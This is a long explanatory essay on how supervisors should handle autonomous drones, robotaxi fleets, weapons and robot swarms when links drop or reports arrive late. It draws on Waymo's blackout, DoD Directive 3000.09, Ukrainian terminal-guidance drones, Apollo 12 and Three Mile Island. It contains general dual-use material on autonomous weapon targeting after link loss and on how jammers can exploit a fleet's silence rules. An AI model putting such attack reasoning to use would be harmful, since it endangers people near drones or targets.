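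If the school is 250 metres from the delivery drone's route, a drone flying at 30 metres a second could reach it in about 8 seconds. The last good report was 20 seconds old when the damaged one arrived, so a rocket-style rule would have brought the drone down 12 seconds earlier, perhaps onto the street beside the school. The operator can do more to prevent this when planning the route than during the flight. A route 1.5 kilometres from the school would allow 50 seconds, enough to wait out most dropouts, and clear landing sites along the way would make it safer to bring the drone down when the time runs out.

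### When a whole fleet asks for help

A system can end up without an answer even when it has not lost contact. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic signals dark. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

Waymo explained the cause in a blog post a few days later. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that choice. Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests that led to a backlog, and the slow replies contributed to traffic jams in some cases. The company had adopted the confirmation step out of caution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller, and the step had worked in smaller outages.

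Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day the cars send five requests a minute and get answers almost at once. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 20 minutes for an answer.

Each request was reasonable on its own. A second opinion helps a car at one broken signal, and a pause of a few seconds barely delays other drivers. But a shared cause led many cars to request help at once, and the rule for requesting it did not account for how busy the staff were. Hiring for an average day would not prevent this, and hiring enough staff for a citywide blackout would leave most of them idle the rest of the year.

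Waymo responded by trusting its cars more. It said it would send information about power cuts to its whole fleet so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue of requests, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle these junctions, though that figure leaves out the cars that got stuck. But if the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car will now make the same mistake with fewer people checking. A fleet could reduce both this risk and the risk of blocked roads by giving each request an expiry time. After that, the car would cross if its own estimate of the danger was low and otherwise pull out of the traffic lane, rather than block the road while waiting for an overloaded human.

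### Weapons that lose their operator

An armed drone can seldom just stop when its link drops, so its operator has to decide beforehand whether it may still attack, and at what. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs this choice. The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform, its makers had to design it so that it would not select and engage new targets by itself when communications were degraded or lost. It could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

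People still cite this rule as current policy, but it does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text. The definitions preserve much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon may still engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, so a weapon that begins choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new wording requires a review of any weapon with such a mode. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

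The practical change may be small, because the 2012 rule was not an absolute ban either. Senior officials could approve a weapon that broke it. But the old text contained a plain instruction about lost communications, which engineers now have to infer from two definitions and a list of exemptions.

Another part of the 2023 text works more like the data-loss clock. A weapon has to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator, so with the link down it has to stop. A weapon that loses contact while still inside its permitted time and area may carry on. The area limit is new, and according to Scharre the paragraph means that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

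The 2023 text is looser about some defensive weapons. Both versions exempt certain supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend people against attacks that leave little time to respond. Scharre notes that the old exemption required people to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new one also covers networked defence with the weapon somewhere else. A remote supervisor depends on the network to stop the weapon, so jamming could remove the supervision that justified the exemption. The department's definition still requires a design that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and the makers of a remote weapon would have to show how operators could do that without a link.

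Human Rights Watch (2023) sees a broader loosening, because testing now has to give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where the old text required measures to "ensure" that it worked as intended. The new text also states that minimising failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications, does not mean never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch replies that it may be right for a weapon without meaningful human control never to engage. The department's position is defensible for a ship under missile attack, where holding fire leaves the crew exposed. It is weaker for a drone hunting vehicles behind enemy lines, because breaking off may only mean missing a chance to strike. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

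The text may soon change again. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and by early October no new version had come to public notice. The 2023 text was therefore the latest available, and it was unknown whether an update would restore an explicit rule on lost communications.

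### Finishing an attack through jamming

In Ukraine, jamming has made lost links common. A small attack drone flown by radio often loses its signal in the last few hundred metres, as it drops low and nears the jammers protecting its target. Without a fallback, it usually crashes or misses.

Terminal guidance is the usual remedy. While the link still works, the operator marks a target in the video. Software on the drone then finds the same object in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone needs no radio link or satellite signal for this, only its camera and flight controls. In a 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate comes from a war in progress, but it suggests why few Ukrainian units would choose a drone that breaks off its attack whenever it loses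 contact.

The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly allows terminal guidance onto a target that an operator has selected. This is a form of continuing with narrower authority, since the drone may finish that attack but not begin another. Just Security cites an American example, the Switchblade 600, which could pursue a selected target after losing its data link. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, had somewhat more latitude. Operators selected the final target groups, and the drones could then use onboard vision to adjust their paths and to pick out and prioritise targets, even after losing the signal.

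Ukrainian intelligence, by contrast, describes Russia's V2U as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. The status of the Turkish Kargu-2 is less clear. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against retreating forces, and some analysts concluded that it was acting autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

The age of the operator's decision makes a large difference. A drone 500 metres from its target at 28 metres a second arrives about 18 seconds after the link drops. A truck moving at 10 metres a second could travel 180 metres in that time, and the drone's camera can follow it. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. In 20 minutes the same truck could be 12 kilometres away. The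 directive leaves unclear whether the swarm could then hunt for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. To do so, the swarm would have to make a new judgement about which vehicles the commander had meant.

Even in the 18-second version, things can go wrong that the operator can no longer correct. The tracker may lose the target in smoke and settle on a similar vehicle, or soldiers beside the target may surrender. Breaking off the attack is also risky, because the drone still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere. Designers can reduce these problems by making the drone break off when the match between frames gets too poor, and by choosing in advance where it should then go.

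### Mission command and its limits as a model

Military commanders had to deal with lost contact long before radio. Before Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson told his captains that if they could not see or understand his signals, they could not go far wrong by placing their ships alongside an enemy's. This lost-link rule gave them a default that needed no further message and served the purpose of the battle as they all understood it.

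Modern armies call the general approach mission command. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves much of the method to them. The commander's intent is the statement of the purpose and the result the commander wants. If the plan fails and the radio is dead, a subordinate can abandon the plan and still serve the intent. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river, but finds the bridge destroyed and an undefended ford two kilometres away. Its captain should move the company to the ford without waiting for permission.

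Directive 3000.09 and mission command start from nearly opposite rules, even though jamming puts a drone in much the same position as the captain. Mission command lets an officer who is cut off choose new objectives. The directive restricts a cut-off semi-autonomous weapon to targets that a person has already selected, a rule that the captain's choice at the ford would break.

There are good reasons for the difference. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles. Officers acquire these through years of training together, as commanders see how subordinates handle surprises. The captain also knows many things that the order left out, such as not to set an ambush at a ford full of refugees. To give a drone an intent, engineers have to express it as instructions or goals that its software can apply, and testing covers only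 some of the situations the drone will meet.

Drones with the same software may also all make the same mistake, much as Waymo's cars all became uncertain together. Captains given the same order would probably misread it in different ways, and some would get it right. Responsibility is harder to assign as well, because an army can discipline a captain who exceeds the intent, but for a drone it has to look to whoever built, approved or sent it.

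The machine has some advantages over the human. Engineers can test a drone's fallback in thousands of simulated link failures, which no army can do with a captain. A machine can also keep exactly to a boundary or time limit under fire, and fear for its own life does not distort its judgement. More capable software may narrow the gap in understanding, but a commander would need evidence of how it behaves when cut off, not just of how well it performs with a working link.

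People with too much faith in an old order can also do great harm. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, went on fighting in the Philippine jungle for 29 years after the Second World War ended. He saw leaflets announcing the surrender but took them for enemy forgeries, and he and his companions killed a number of local people. He had been told to keep fighting until his superiors came back for him, so his orders had no end date, and only a message from someone he trusted could stop him. In 1974 his former commander travelled there and relieved him of duty in person.

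Both gaps are easier to close in a machine. An operator can give every permission an expiry time and sign the recall order cryptographically, so the machine can tell a real order from a forged one. The permission still expires if jamming blocks the recall order.

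## Finding out what has failed: the system, the sensor or the link

When a drone's report looks wrong, the fault may lie in the drone, in the sensor that took the reading or in the link that carried it. A drone that has gone off course may need to land, while one with a bad sensor may only need to switch to another, and a bad link may clear up on its own. The supervisor can check reports in much the same way that a drone checks a signature to tell a real recall order from a forged one.

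### Testing the report

The supervisor's software can start by checking how old a report is. Each message can carry a time stamp and a sequence number. If message 415 follows message 412, two are missing. If 412 arrives twice, either the radio has repeated it or somebody has recorded it and sent it again. Time stamps work only if the clocks agree, and they show the age of a reading only if the sensor adds them when it takes the reading. If the drone's transmitter adds them instead, a frozen sensor can supply the same position for a minute with a fresh time on every copy.

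The next test is for damage in transit. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A 16-bit check misses about one in 65,000 randomly damaged messages. It can't detect errors made before the sender calculates the number, so a wrong height from a faulty sensor will pass.

An error check doesn't stop forgery, because a forger can calculate the check value too. To test whether a report is authentic, the drone and the ground station need to share a secret key, which the drone uses to produce a code that nobody without the key can imitate. The code must also cover the time and sequence number, or an attacker could replay yesterday's genuine report that all was well. A valid code shows only who sent the message, and a drone receiving counterfeit satellite signals will attach a valid code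 to a false position.

Software can check in milliseconds whether a report about the drone is old, garbled or forged. The supervisor should treat a report that fails any of these three tests as missing, and so still needs a rule for missing reports.

To tell whether the sensor or the drone is at fault, the supervisor needs a second source that fails for different reasons, such as a ground radar. If the radar and the drone's position sensor both show the drone 250 metres east of its route, the drone has probably gone off course. If the radar shows it on the route, the position sensor is more likely to be at fault.

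The supervisor has to know what makes the display change. A screen might switch to "landing" when the order to land goes out, when the drone acknowledges it, or when the drone's height begins to fall, and only the last of these reflects what the drone is doing.

The report that placed the delivery drone over the school failed its error check, so the supervisor can conclude very little from the 250 metres. The obvious next step is to request the position again, which takes about a second if the link is working. Software may also be able to recognise the type of fault in a link. Northwestern University's *Dynamic Allocation of Autonomy* describes a pilot study in which researchers deliberately degraded the channel between people and robots, and predicted when it was degraded and in what way.

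### When silence is evidence

The earlier calculations assumed that noise was unrelated to faults, but the two are often related, because one electrical failure can stop both a motor and a radio. How much the supervisor should infer from a drone's silence depends on how often healthy drones also go silent. The table uses the same 2% prior and 4.8% threshold as the earlier calculations.

| | Quiet airspace | Heavy jamming |
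|---|---|---|
| Faulty drones that go silent | 50% | 90% |
| Sound drones that go silent | 5% | 80% |
| Probability of a fault after silence | 17% | 2.2% |
| Better choice | Step in | Let it fly |

In quiet airspace, 1,000 flights produce 59 silent drones, of which 10 are faulty. Under heavy jamming, they produce 802, of which 18 are faulty. More of the faulty drones go silent under jamming, but silence is much weaker evidence of a fault, because it is only slightly more common among faulty drones than among working ones. The same calculation works for corrupted reports.

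A supervisor may not know whether anyone is jamming. With these figures, landing a silent drone is still justified as long as the chance of jamming is below about 26%. Other drones can help the supervisor judge whether there is jamming. If jamming affects 1% of flights in the area, a single silent drone has a 15% chance of being faulty. If three neighbouring drones have also gone silent, jamming is almost certain and the chance of a fault falls to 2.3%. This assumes that, without jamming, the drones would go silent independently. If all four installed the same software update that morning, the update may have broken them all, and landing them could be right.

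### Jamming to force a stop or hide a fault

An attacker who knows the rule for silent drones can exploit it. If they always land, somebody with a cheap jammer can bring them down, perhaps to steal the parcels. If they always fly on, an attacker can steer one off course with false navigation signals and jam its reports so that the supervisor doesn't find out.

The 2.2% in the table assumes that the jamming is unrelated to the faults. Suppose that, out of 1,000 flights in the jammed area, an attacker diverts 30 fault-free drones and makes sure that all 30 go silent. Of the 808 drones that are now silent, 48 are off course, or 5.9%, which is enough to justify a landing. The supervisor therefore has to consider who might be jamming and why, as well as how much jamming there is.

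Acting unpredictably helps only a little. Suppose the jammer blocks the drone's reports but an order to land still gets through, and landing prevents all the harm from a diverted drone. With the same losses as before, the best random strategy is to land about 95% of silent drones. The expected loss is then 4.76 units whether the attacker jams a working drone or diverts one, compared with up to 5 units from landing every silent drone. Preparing landing sites that cut the loss from a needless landing to 1 unit would help far more, and having several would make it harder for a thief to guess where to wait. A second radio link on a different frequency would also force the attacker to jam both.

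### Lightning strikes Apollo 12

On 14 November 1969, lightning struck Apollo 12 about 36.5 seconds after lift-off and again at 52 seconds. According to *Analysis of Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* (Godfrey, Mathews and McDivitt, 1970), the first strike disconnected all three fuel cells, the spacecraft's main power source, from its electrical circuits. Protective switches were supposed to disconnect the cells if the current stayed dangerously high for long enough, but the cells could not have supplied that much current so quickly. The sudden change in voltage had most likely tripped the switches, so they had responded to a false alarm.

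When batteries took over the load, the voltage dropped and knocked out the signal conditioning equipment. As Vice explains, this equipment converted raw sensor signals into standard voltages for the instruments and for transmission to Earth. The controllers' data turned to gibberish, according to a history published by NASA. Most of the sensors and the radio still worked, but the equipment between them had lost the voltage it needed.

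The crew had trouble sorting out the warnings too. According to NASA's *Apollo 12 Onboard Voice Transcription* (1970), the commander, Pete Conrad, read out a list of warning lights 71 seconds into the flight. A few seconds later he said, "Maybe it's just the indicator," and asked what the voltmeter read. It read 24 volts, which was low, so at least part of the electrical trouble was real.

Controllers could have ended the flight. NASA's prelaunch report describes three kinds of launch abort that would have brought the capsule down early, without a Moon landing. But John Aaron, the controller responsible for the electrical systems, recognised the pattern in the garbled numbers. He had seen a similar one a year earlier, when a launch pad test team accidentally let the voltage drop. He suggested switching the signal conditioning equipment to its auxiliary setting, which, according to NASA (2019),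 allowed it to work at low voltage.

The instruction reached the crew at 1 minute 36 seconds, about a minute after the first strike. Conrad misheard it and had to ask what it meant. At 2 minutes 19 seconds Mission Control told the crew to reset the fuel cells, and by 3 minutes 2 seconds Conrad reported that they were back on. Aaron had not been certain. In the Texas A&M Foundation's *Shoot for the Moon*, the flight director, Gerry Griffin, recalls that Aaron told him to "try" the switch, and that they had never touched it in simulations. Trying it was reasonable because a wrong guess would have wasted a few seconds, whereas aborting by mistake would have ended the mission.

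The crew also had time to try it because a separate computer was steering the rocket. This computer checked its own readings. According to Godfrey and colleagues, one angle appeared to change by 2.8 degrees in 40 milliseconds. The computer accepted changes of at most 0.4 degrees, so it rejected the reading and used the previous one. When two counters measuring the rocket's acceleration disagreed, it used the one closer to what the engines should have been producing. The spacecraft's own guidance platform was tumbling, and the crew left it alone until the rocket had carried them almost to orbit.

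### The lamp at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out.

A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close.

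Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The system was losing water, but the operators judged how much it held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that kept the cooling water under pressure, and that level was rising. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely, because pressure would then be harder to control. A few minutes later they shut down one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. As the system's pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressuriser, so the level there kept rising while the reactor emptied.

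Other signs pointed to a leak:

- The pipe leading from the relief valve reached 285°F. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve.
- At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building.
- At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons than usual in the core, a sign of steam there.
- Soon after 5:00 the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water.

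The operators attributed the hot pipe to a slight valve leak that usually kept it hot, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. Another procedure required them to close a backup valve at 130°F, but the pipe was normally near 200°F, so the rule was no longer much use as a warning. They were also dealing with more than 100 alarms. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

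At 6:22 someone finally closed the backup valve. Witnesses disagreed about why. A representative of the reactor's supplier had asked about it on a conference call, but one operator testified that he and his colleagues couldn't think of anything else to do. Pressure began to rise, but the operators did not restore the full flow of emergency water for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered.

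### Could the operators have found the leak in time?

The operators at Three Mile Island had about two hours before the core was badly damaged, while Aaron had about a minute, so a shortage of time does not explain why the operators failed. The sump alarm sounded after 11 minutes. If they had closed the backup valve then, they would have stopped the leak more than two hours earlier, and the rise in pressure would have suggested where the water had been going. Like Aaron's switch, the valve offered an easy test that was also the remedy, and the operators could have reopened it if they were wrong.

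It is less clear that they could have made the diagnosis before they cut back the emergency water. The Commission concluded that the combination of falling pressure and steady temperature should have alerted them even then. But it also found that their training was deficient and that the procedures were confusing enough to lead them to do what they did. George Kunder, a senior engineer who arrived at 4:45, had never seen such a high water level with such low pressure. Commissioner Thomas Pigford noted in a supplementary statement that the procedures gave no steps for working out the problem from the information in the control room.

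Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at the supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had warned that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off emergency cooling in a similar incident. He had urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but none were sent. Aaron's test was about as long ago, but he had seen the odd numbers himself and was at the console when they came back. An organisation cannot rely on such luck, but it can collect examples of how particular failures change the readings and train supervisors to recognise them.

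Stepping in also meant different things in the two cases. On Apollo 12, a safety device disconnected working fuel cells, and the crew reconnected them after Aaron's switch restored the data. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were responding correctly to a real leak, and the operators overrode them because they had misunderstood a reading. The Commission found that the accident would have stayed relatively insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on. Trusting the automatic system by default would have served them better, because it was already taking the cautious action. Supervisors should require strong evidence before overriding a system that is acting cautiously, and they should first check the reading that prompted them to intervene.

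### When two sources are wrong together

Two readings can agree without providing two pieces of evidence, as the light and the level reading did at Three Mile Island. The light suggested that no water was escaping, but it would have looked the same whether or not the valve had stuck open. The level reading suggested that there was plenty of water, but the level was rising partly because the valve had stuck open.

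On Apollo 12, one lightning strike set off all nine electrical warnings that Conrad read out, which could have looked like nine separate failures. Lightning also destroyed nine sensors in the same general area of the spacecraft, including the propellant gauges for four separate tanks. Comparing those gauges with each other would have been useless, so the crew had to work out how much propellant was left another way.

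When two alarms share errors, the second can add much less evidence of a fault. Suppose a drone has two alarms, each as accurate as the earlier clean alarm, which raised the probability of a fault, p, to 27% on its own. If their errors are independent, p rises to 87% when both go off. If half of each alarm's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a glitch in a satellite receiver that supplies them both, p rises to only 39%. If all their errors are shared, the second alarm adds nothing and p stays at 27%.

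All these figures are above the drone's threshold, but the difference between them matters more when a needless intervention does more harm. If it would do as much harm as a missed fault, the threshold is 50%, and a supervisor who wrongly treats the alarms as independent will step in when the probability of a fault is 39% and it would be better to wait.

Shared causes of failure also make majority votes less reliable. If two of three height sensors use the same faulty software, they can outvote the one that is right, and adding a fourth with that software enlarges the wrong majority. Designers can look for shared causes by asking what single event would make two sources wrong in the same direction, such as a power failure, a software update or a technician miscalibrating both. A supervisor who wants to check a drone's position should use ground radar, even if it is less precise, rather than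 a second display fed by the drone's own satellite receiver, because that display would repeat the receiver's errors.

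## Acting on information that arrives late

A report can pass every test for damage and forgery and still be out of date, so a supervisor who acts on it may correct a deviation that a delivery drone no longer has. The next report is also late, so it may show the same deviation and prompt a second correction.

### Why late corrections overshoot

A simple model shows the problem. At each step, the supervisor removes a fraction k of the deviation that the drone had d steps ago:

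New deviation = current deviation − k × (deviation d steps ago)

Suppose a single gust pushes the drone 10 metres east at step 0. The table shows its deviation in metres, with west as negative.

| Delay and correction | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, k = 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step, k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two steps, k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
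| One step, k = 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With one step of delay and k = 1, the supervisor first sees the deviation at step 1 and orders the drone 10 metres west. By step 2 the drone is back on its route, but the screen shows its position at step 1, so the supervisor orders another 10 metres west. The drone swings from side to side indefinitely, although every order was right for the position on the screen. With two steps of delay the swings grow, and by step 10 the drone is 40 metres east.

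The drone settles on its route only if k, the fraction of the reported deviation that the supervisor removes at each step, is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with one step of delay and below 0.62 with two. Without delay, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, which shrinks it if k is between 0 and 2. With one step of delay, a deviation that changes by a constant factor z at each step must satisfy z² − z + k = 0. If k is above 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the drone oscillates, and the swings die out only if k is below 1. With d steps of delay, the limit on k is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), so with ten steps the supervisor can safely remove only about 15% of the reported deviation at a time.

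*Passivity-Based Control of Human-Robotic Networks with Inter-Robot Communication Delays and Experimental Verification* (2017) describes an experiment with real robots in which an operator steered some directly while others followed them. The operator's commands were smooth when there was no communication delay between the robots, but with a delay, the operator kept adjusting the commands after 50 seconds because some robots followed late.

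### Ways of steering through a delay

Smaller corrections are the easiest remedy. With one step of delay, a supervisor who removes a quarter of the reported deviation each time never overshoots, though the drone is still 1.1 metres off at step 6. But corrections can also be too small. If the deviation grows by 20% per step when nobody acts, the supervisor has to remove more than 20% but less than 100% of the reported deviation. If the deviation doubles at every step, no fixed fraction works.

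In the 1960s, Sheridan and William Ferrell studied people working a remote manipulator arm through a transmission delay. The operators tended to make a short move, wait to see the result, and then make the next one. This move-and-wait strategy avoids the swings caused by overcorrecting, but each move adds a full delay to the job. With a three-second delay, a task of eight moves takes about 24 seconds longer.

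In the drone model, moving and waiting raises the limit on k back to 2 however long the delay is, because the supervisor never corrects the same deviation twice. With one step of delay, a full correction returns the drone to its route by step 2, much sooner than the quarter corrections do. But a second gust during the wait goes uncorrected until the wait is over.

The supervisor can also command a goal instead of a movement. "Move 10 metres west" is right only while the drone is 10 metres east of its route, but "return to the centre line" is still right several seconds later. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues with four ways of controlling a robot. The more the robot could decide for itself, the longer its operator could leave it alone without a serious loss of performance.

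*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports a similar advantage for people using a helper robot to herd a swarm. They did better, with less mental effort, when they gave the robot whole tasks than when they drove it by hand, though some also wanted to be able to override a task and drive. But a machine given a goal has to find its own way there, so a drone with a false satellite position will "return" to the wrong line. A goal can also go out of date, for example if the customer cancels the order.

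A predictive display takes the last report, adds the effect of the commands already sent, and shows where the machine should be now. In the drone example, it would show the supervisor at step 2 that the first correction had already dealt with the gust. The display's accuracy depends on what the prediction leaves out. Suppose reports are ten steps late and the prediction leaves out a steady wind that pushes the drone 2 metres east per step. If the supervisor corrects every error the display shows, the drone will end up 22 metres off its route while the display shows it 2 metres off.

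### When a swarm does better left alone

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested a predictive display and asked whether operators should sometimes wait even when they could act. Twenty-one people each steered a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets.

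Each robot misread the ordered direction by a random amount. The robots corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their directions with their neighbours', which took time, and each new order brought the errors back. Suppose the robots' directions differ by 40 degrees after an order and averaging halves the difference every two seconds. An operator who sends a new order every four seconds never gets the difference below 10 degrees, while one who waits ten seconds between orders gets it down to about 1 degree.

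Walker and colleagues call this benefit of waiting neglect benevolence, meaning that an early command can do more harm than a later one. An older measure, neglect tolerance, instead counts waiting as a loss to minimize. It is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance suffers.

Each participant worked under three conditions: no delay, a 10-second delay in each direction, and the same delay with a display that predicted the robots' positions. Under delay, participants had to wait 20 seconds to see the effect of an order.

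| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Direction orders sent | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Swarm connectivity (higher means better connected) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay made operators send fewer orders, which helped the swarm hold together. But operators also found significantly fewer targets than without delay. The experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting between orders from the harm of seeing old positions. A cleaner test would give operators current positions and make some of them pause between orders.

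The display recovered most of the lost targets. The remaining gap of one target was not statistically significant, though with 21 people a real difference of that size could easily go undetected.

There is stronger theoretical support for waiting. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command. They note that people have limited ability to estimate that moment, so software could help. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people could learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing how close the robots were to agreement could improve people's performance.

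An operator without such a display could use rougher signs. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests looking at the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm is keeping its direction, and how well it is holding together.

A swarm that doesn't hold formation can frustrate an operator even when the operator's information is current. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), people steered small robots with hand movements. Under the simpler of two controllers, robots drifted out of formation, and several participants found that moving their hand to correct the drift pushed the robots further out of place.

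### Stepping in too early

A single robot may also recover if its supervisor gives it time. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Of these people, 11 were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. They could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation and compared how much more of the tunnel the robot covered with what it covered without help.

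Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. Their interventions brought no significant gain over leaving the robot alone, and some reduced the area it covered. The other two groups did better than the robot alone. In the third tunnel, however, the robot did better on its own than the participants did. It made steady progress until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one, and few participants noticed. After another tunnel, one experienced participant said the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

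Confidence was a poor guide to who should step in. Among the 19 people who gave confidence ratings, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8, and the middle group 4.2, even though the middle group did better than the novices.

The study doesn't establish that novices should simply wait longer, because it doesn't show how much of the difference between the groups came from timing. The experienced operators also chose better directions, sending the robot away from the obstacle, while novices sometimes sent it back into a narrow passage. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four people, which can make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The participants also saw the robot's progress without a link delay, so the study shows that people can intervene too soon even with prompt information.

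In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) of Coventry University studied how a display affects this urge to step in. Twenty-four people monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated cars, for 15 minutes each, and had to spot cars that were stuck. They stepped in by handing a car to an imaginary second operator. Each car's video had a coloured border that normally turned amber once the car had been stationary for ten seconds. Amber meant that the stop was probably temporary. A timer showed how long the car had stood still, and a text message gave the reason.

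For some stops near the end of each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert. People then stepped in more often, both when the car needed help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help. People were also more likely to step in the longer a stop lasted (a correlation of 0.83). Stops for passengers getting in or out accounted for 54% of the needless interventions. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the operators could not see the passengers' progress.

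Bogg and Birrell attribute this to action bias, a preference for acting over watching, and to the discomfort of leaving a task unresolved. There could also be a more rational explanation, since the operators had learned to expect amber after ten seconds and its absence suggested that the car had not registered its own stop. The missing alerts also always came late in a trial, when the operators may have been more tired or impatient.

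The alert reassured operators, which reduced needless interventions but also made them less likely to help cars that were stuck. The cars' messages had a stronger effect than the border. Operators helped 92% of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on these messages works well only if the car can detect when it is stuck.

### Five interventions underground

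In the September 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, each team sent robots into an underground course to find objects such as backpacks and phones. Only one person per team was allowed to supervise the robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the run of the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE, which came third with four robots.

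The supervisor took manual control five times in 60 minutes, not counting the robots' launches. Two of these interventions made a real difference, leading to eight of the team's 18 finds. One got a robot through a narrow cave corridor and the other through thick fog that its own software could not plan a path through. (The paper's text credits six finds to the fog intervention and two to the corridor, but its table reverses the numbers.) Two other interventions were short precautions to keep robots from leaving the course, which they were unlikely to do anyway.

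The remaining intervention failed. The supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to drive a four-legged robot down a flight of stairs, but the link kept dropping out. Driving by hand requires a steady stream of video from the robot and commands to it. A single order to go down the stairs would have needed only a moment of contact, but the robot could not have carried it out. Its sensors could not detect the steps from above, and it could descend safely only by walking backwards, which its software did not support.

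The five interventions took a total of 18 minutes, 30% of the run, and the supervisor could do little else in that time. According to Biggie and colleagues, the supervisor had too much to do and so missed three objects that the robots had sent information about. Even so, a rule of leaving the robots alone would have lost what the supervisor gained by stepping in at the fog and the corridor. The supervisor did best by stepping in when the robots lacked a needed ability, the video was good enough to drive by, and the other robots could manage on their own.

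### Blocking whatever might be unsafe

Waiting is justified only if the system is in no danger meanwhile. When a collision is possible, software can default strictly to caution. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build this default into a shield, a program that checks each action before a machine takes it and replaces any that could lead to an accident.

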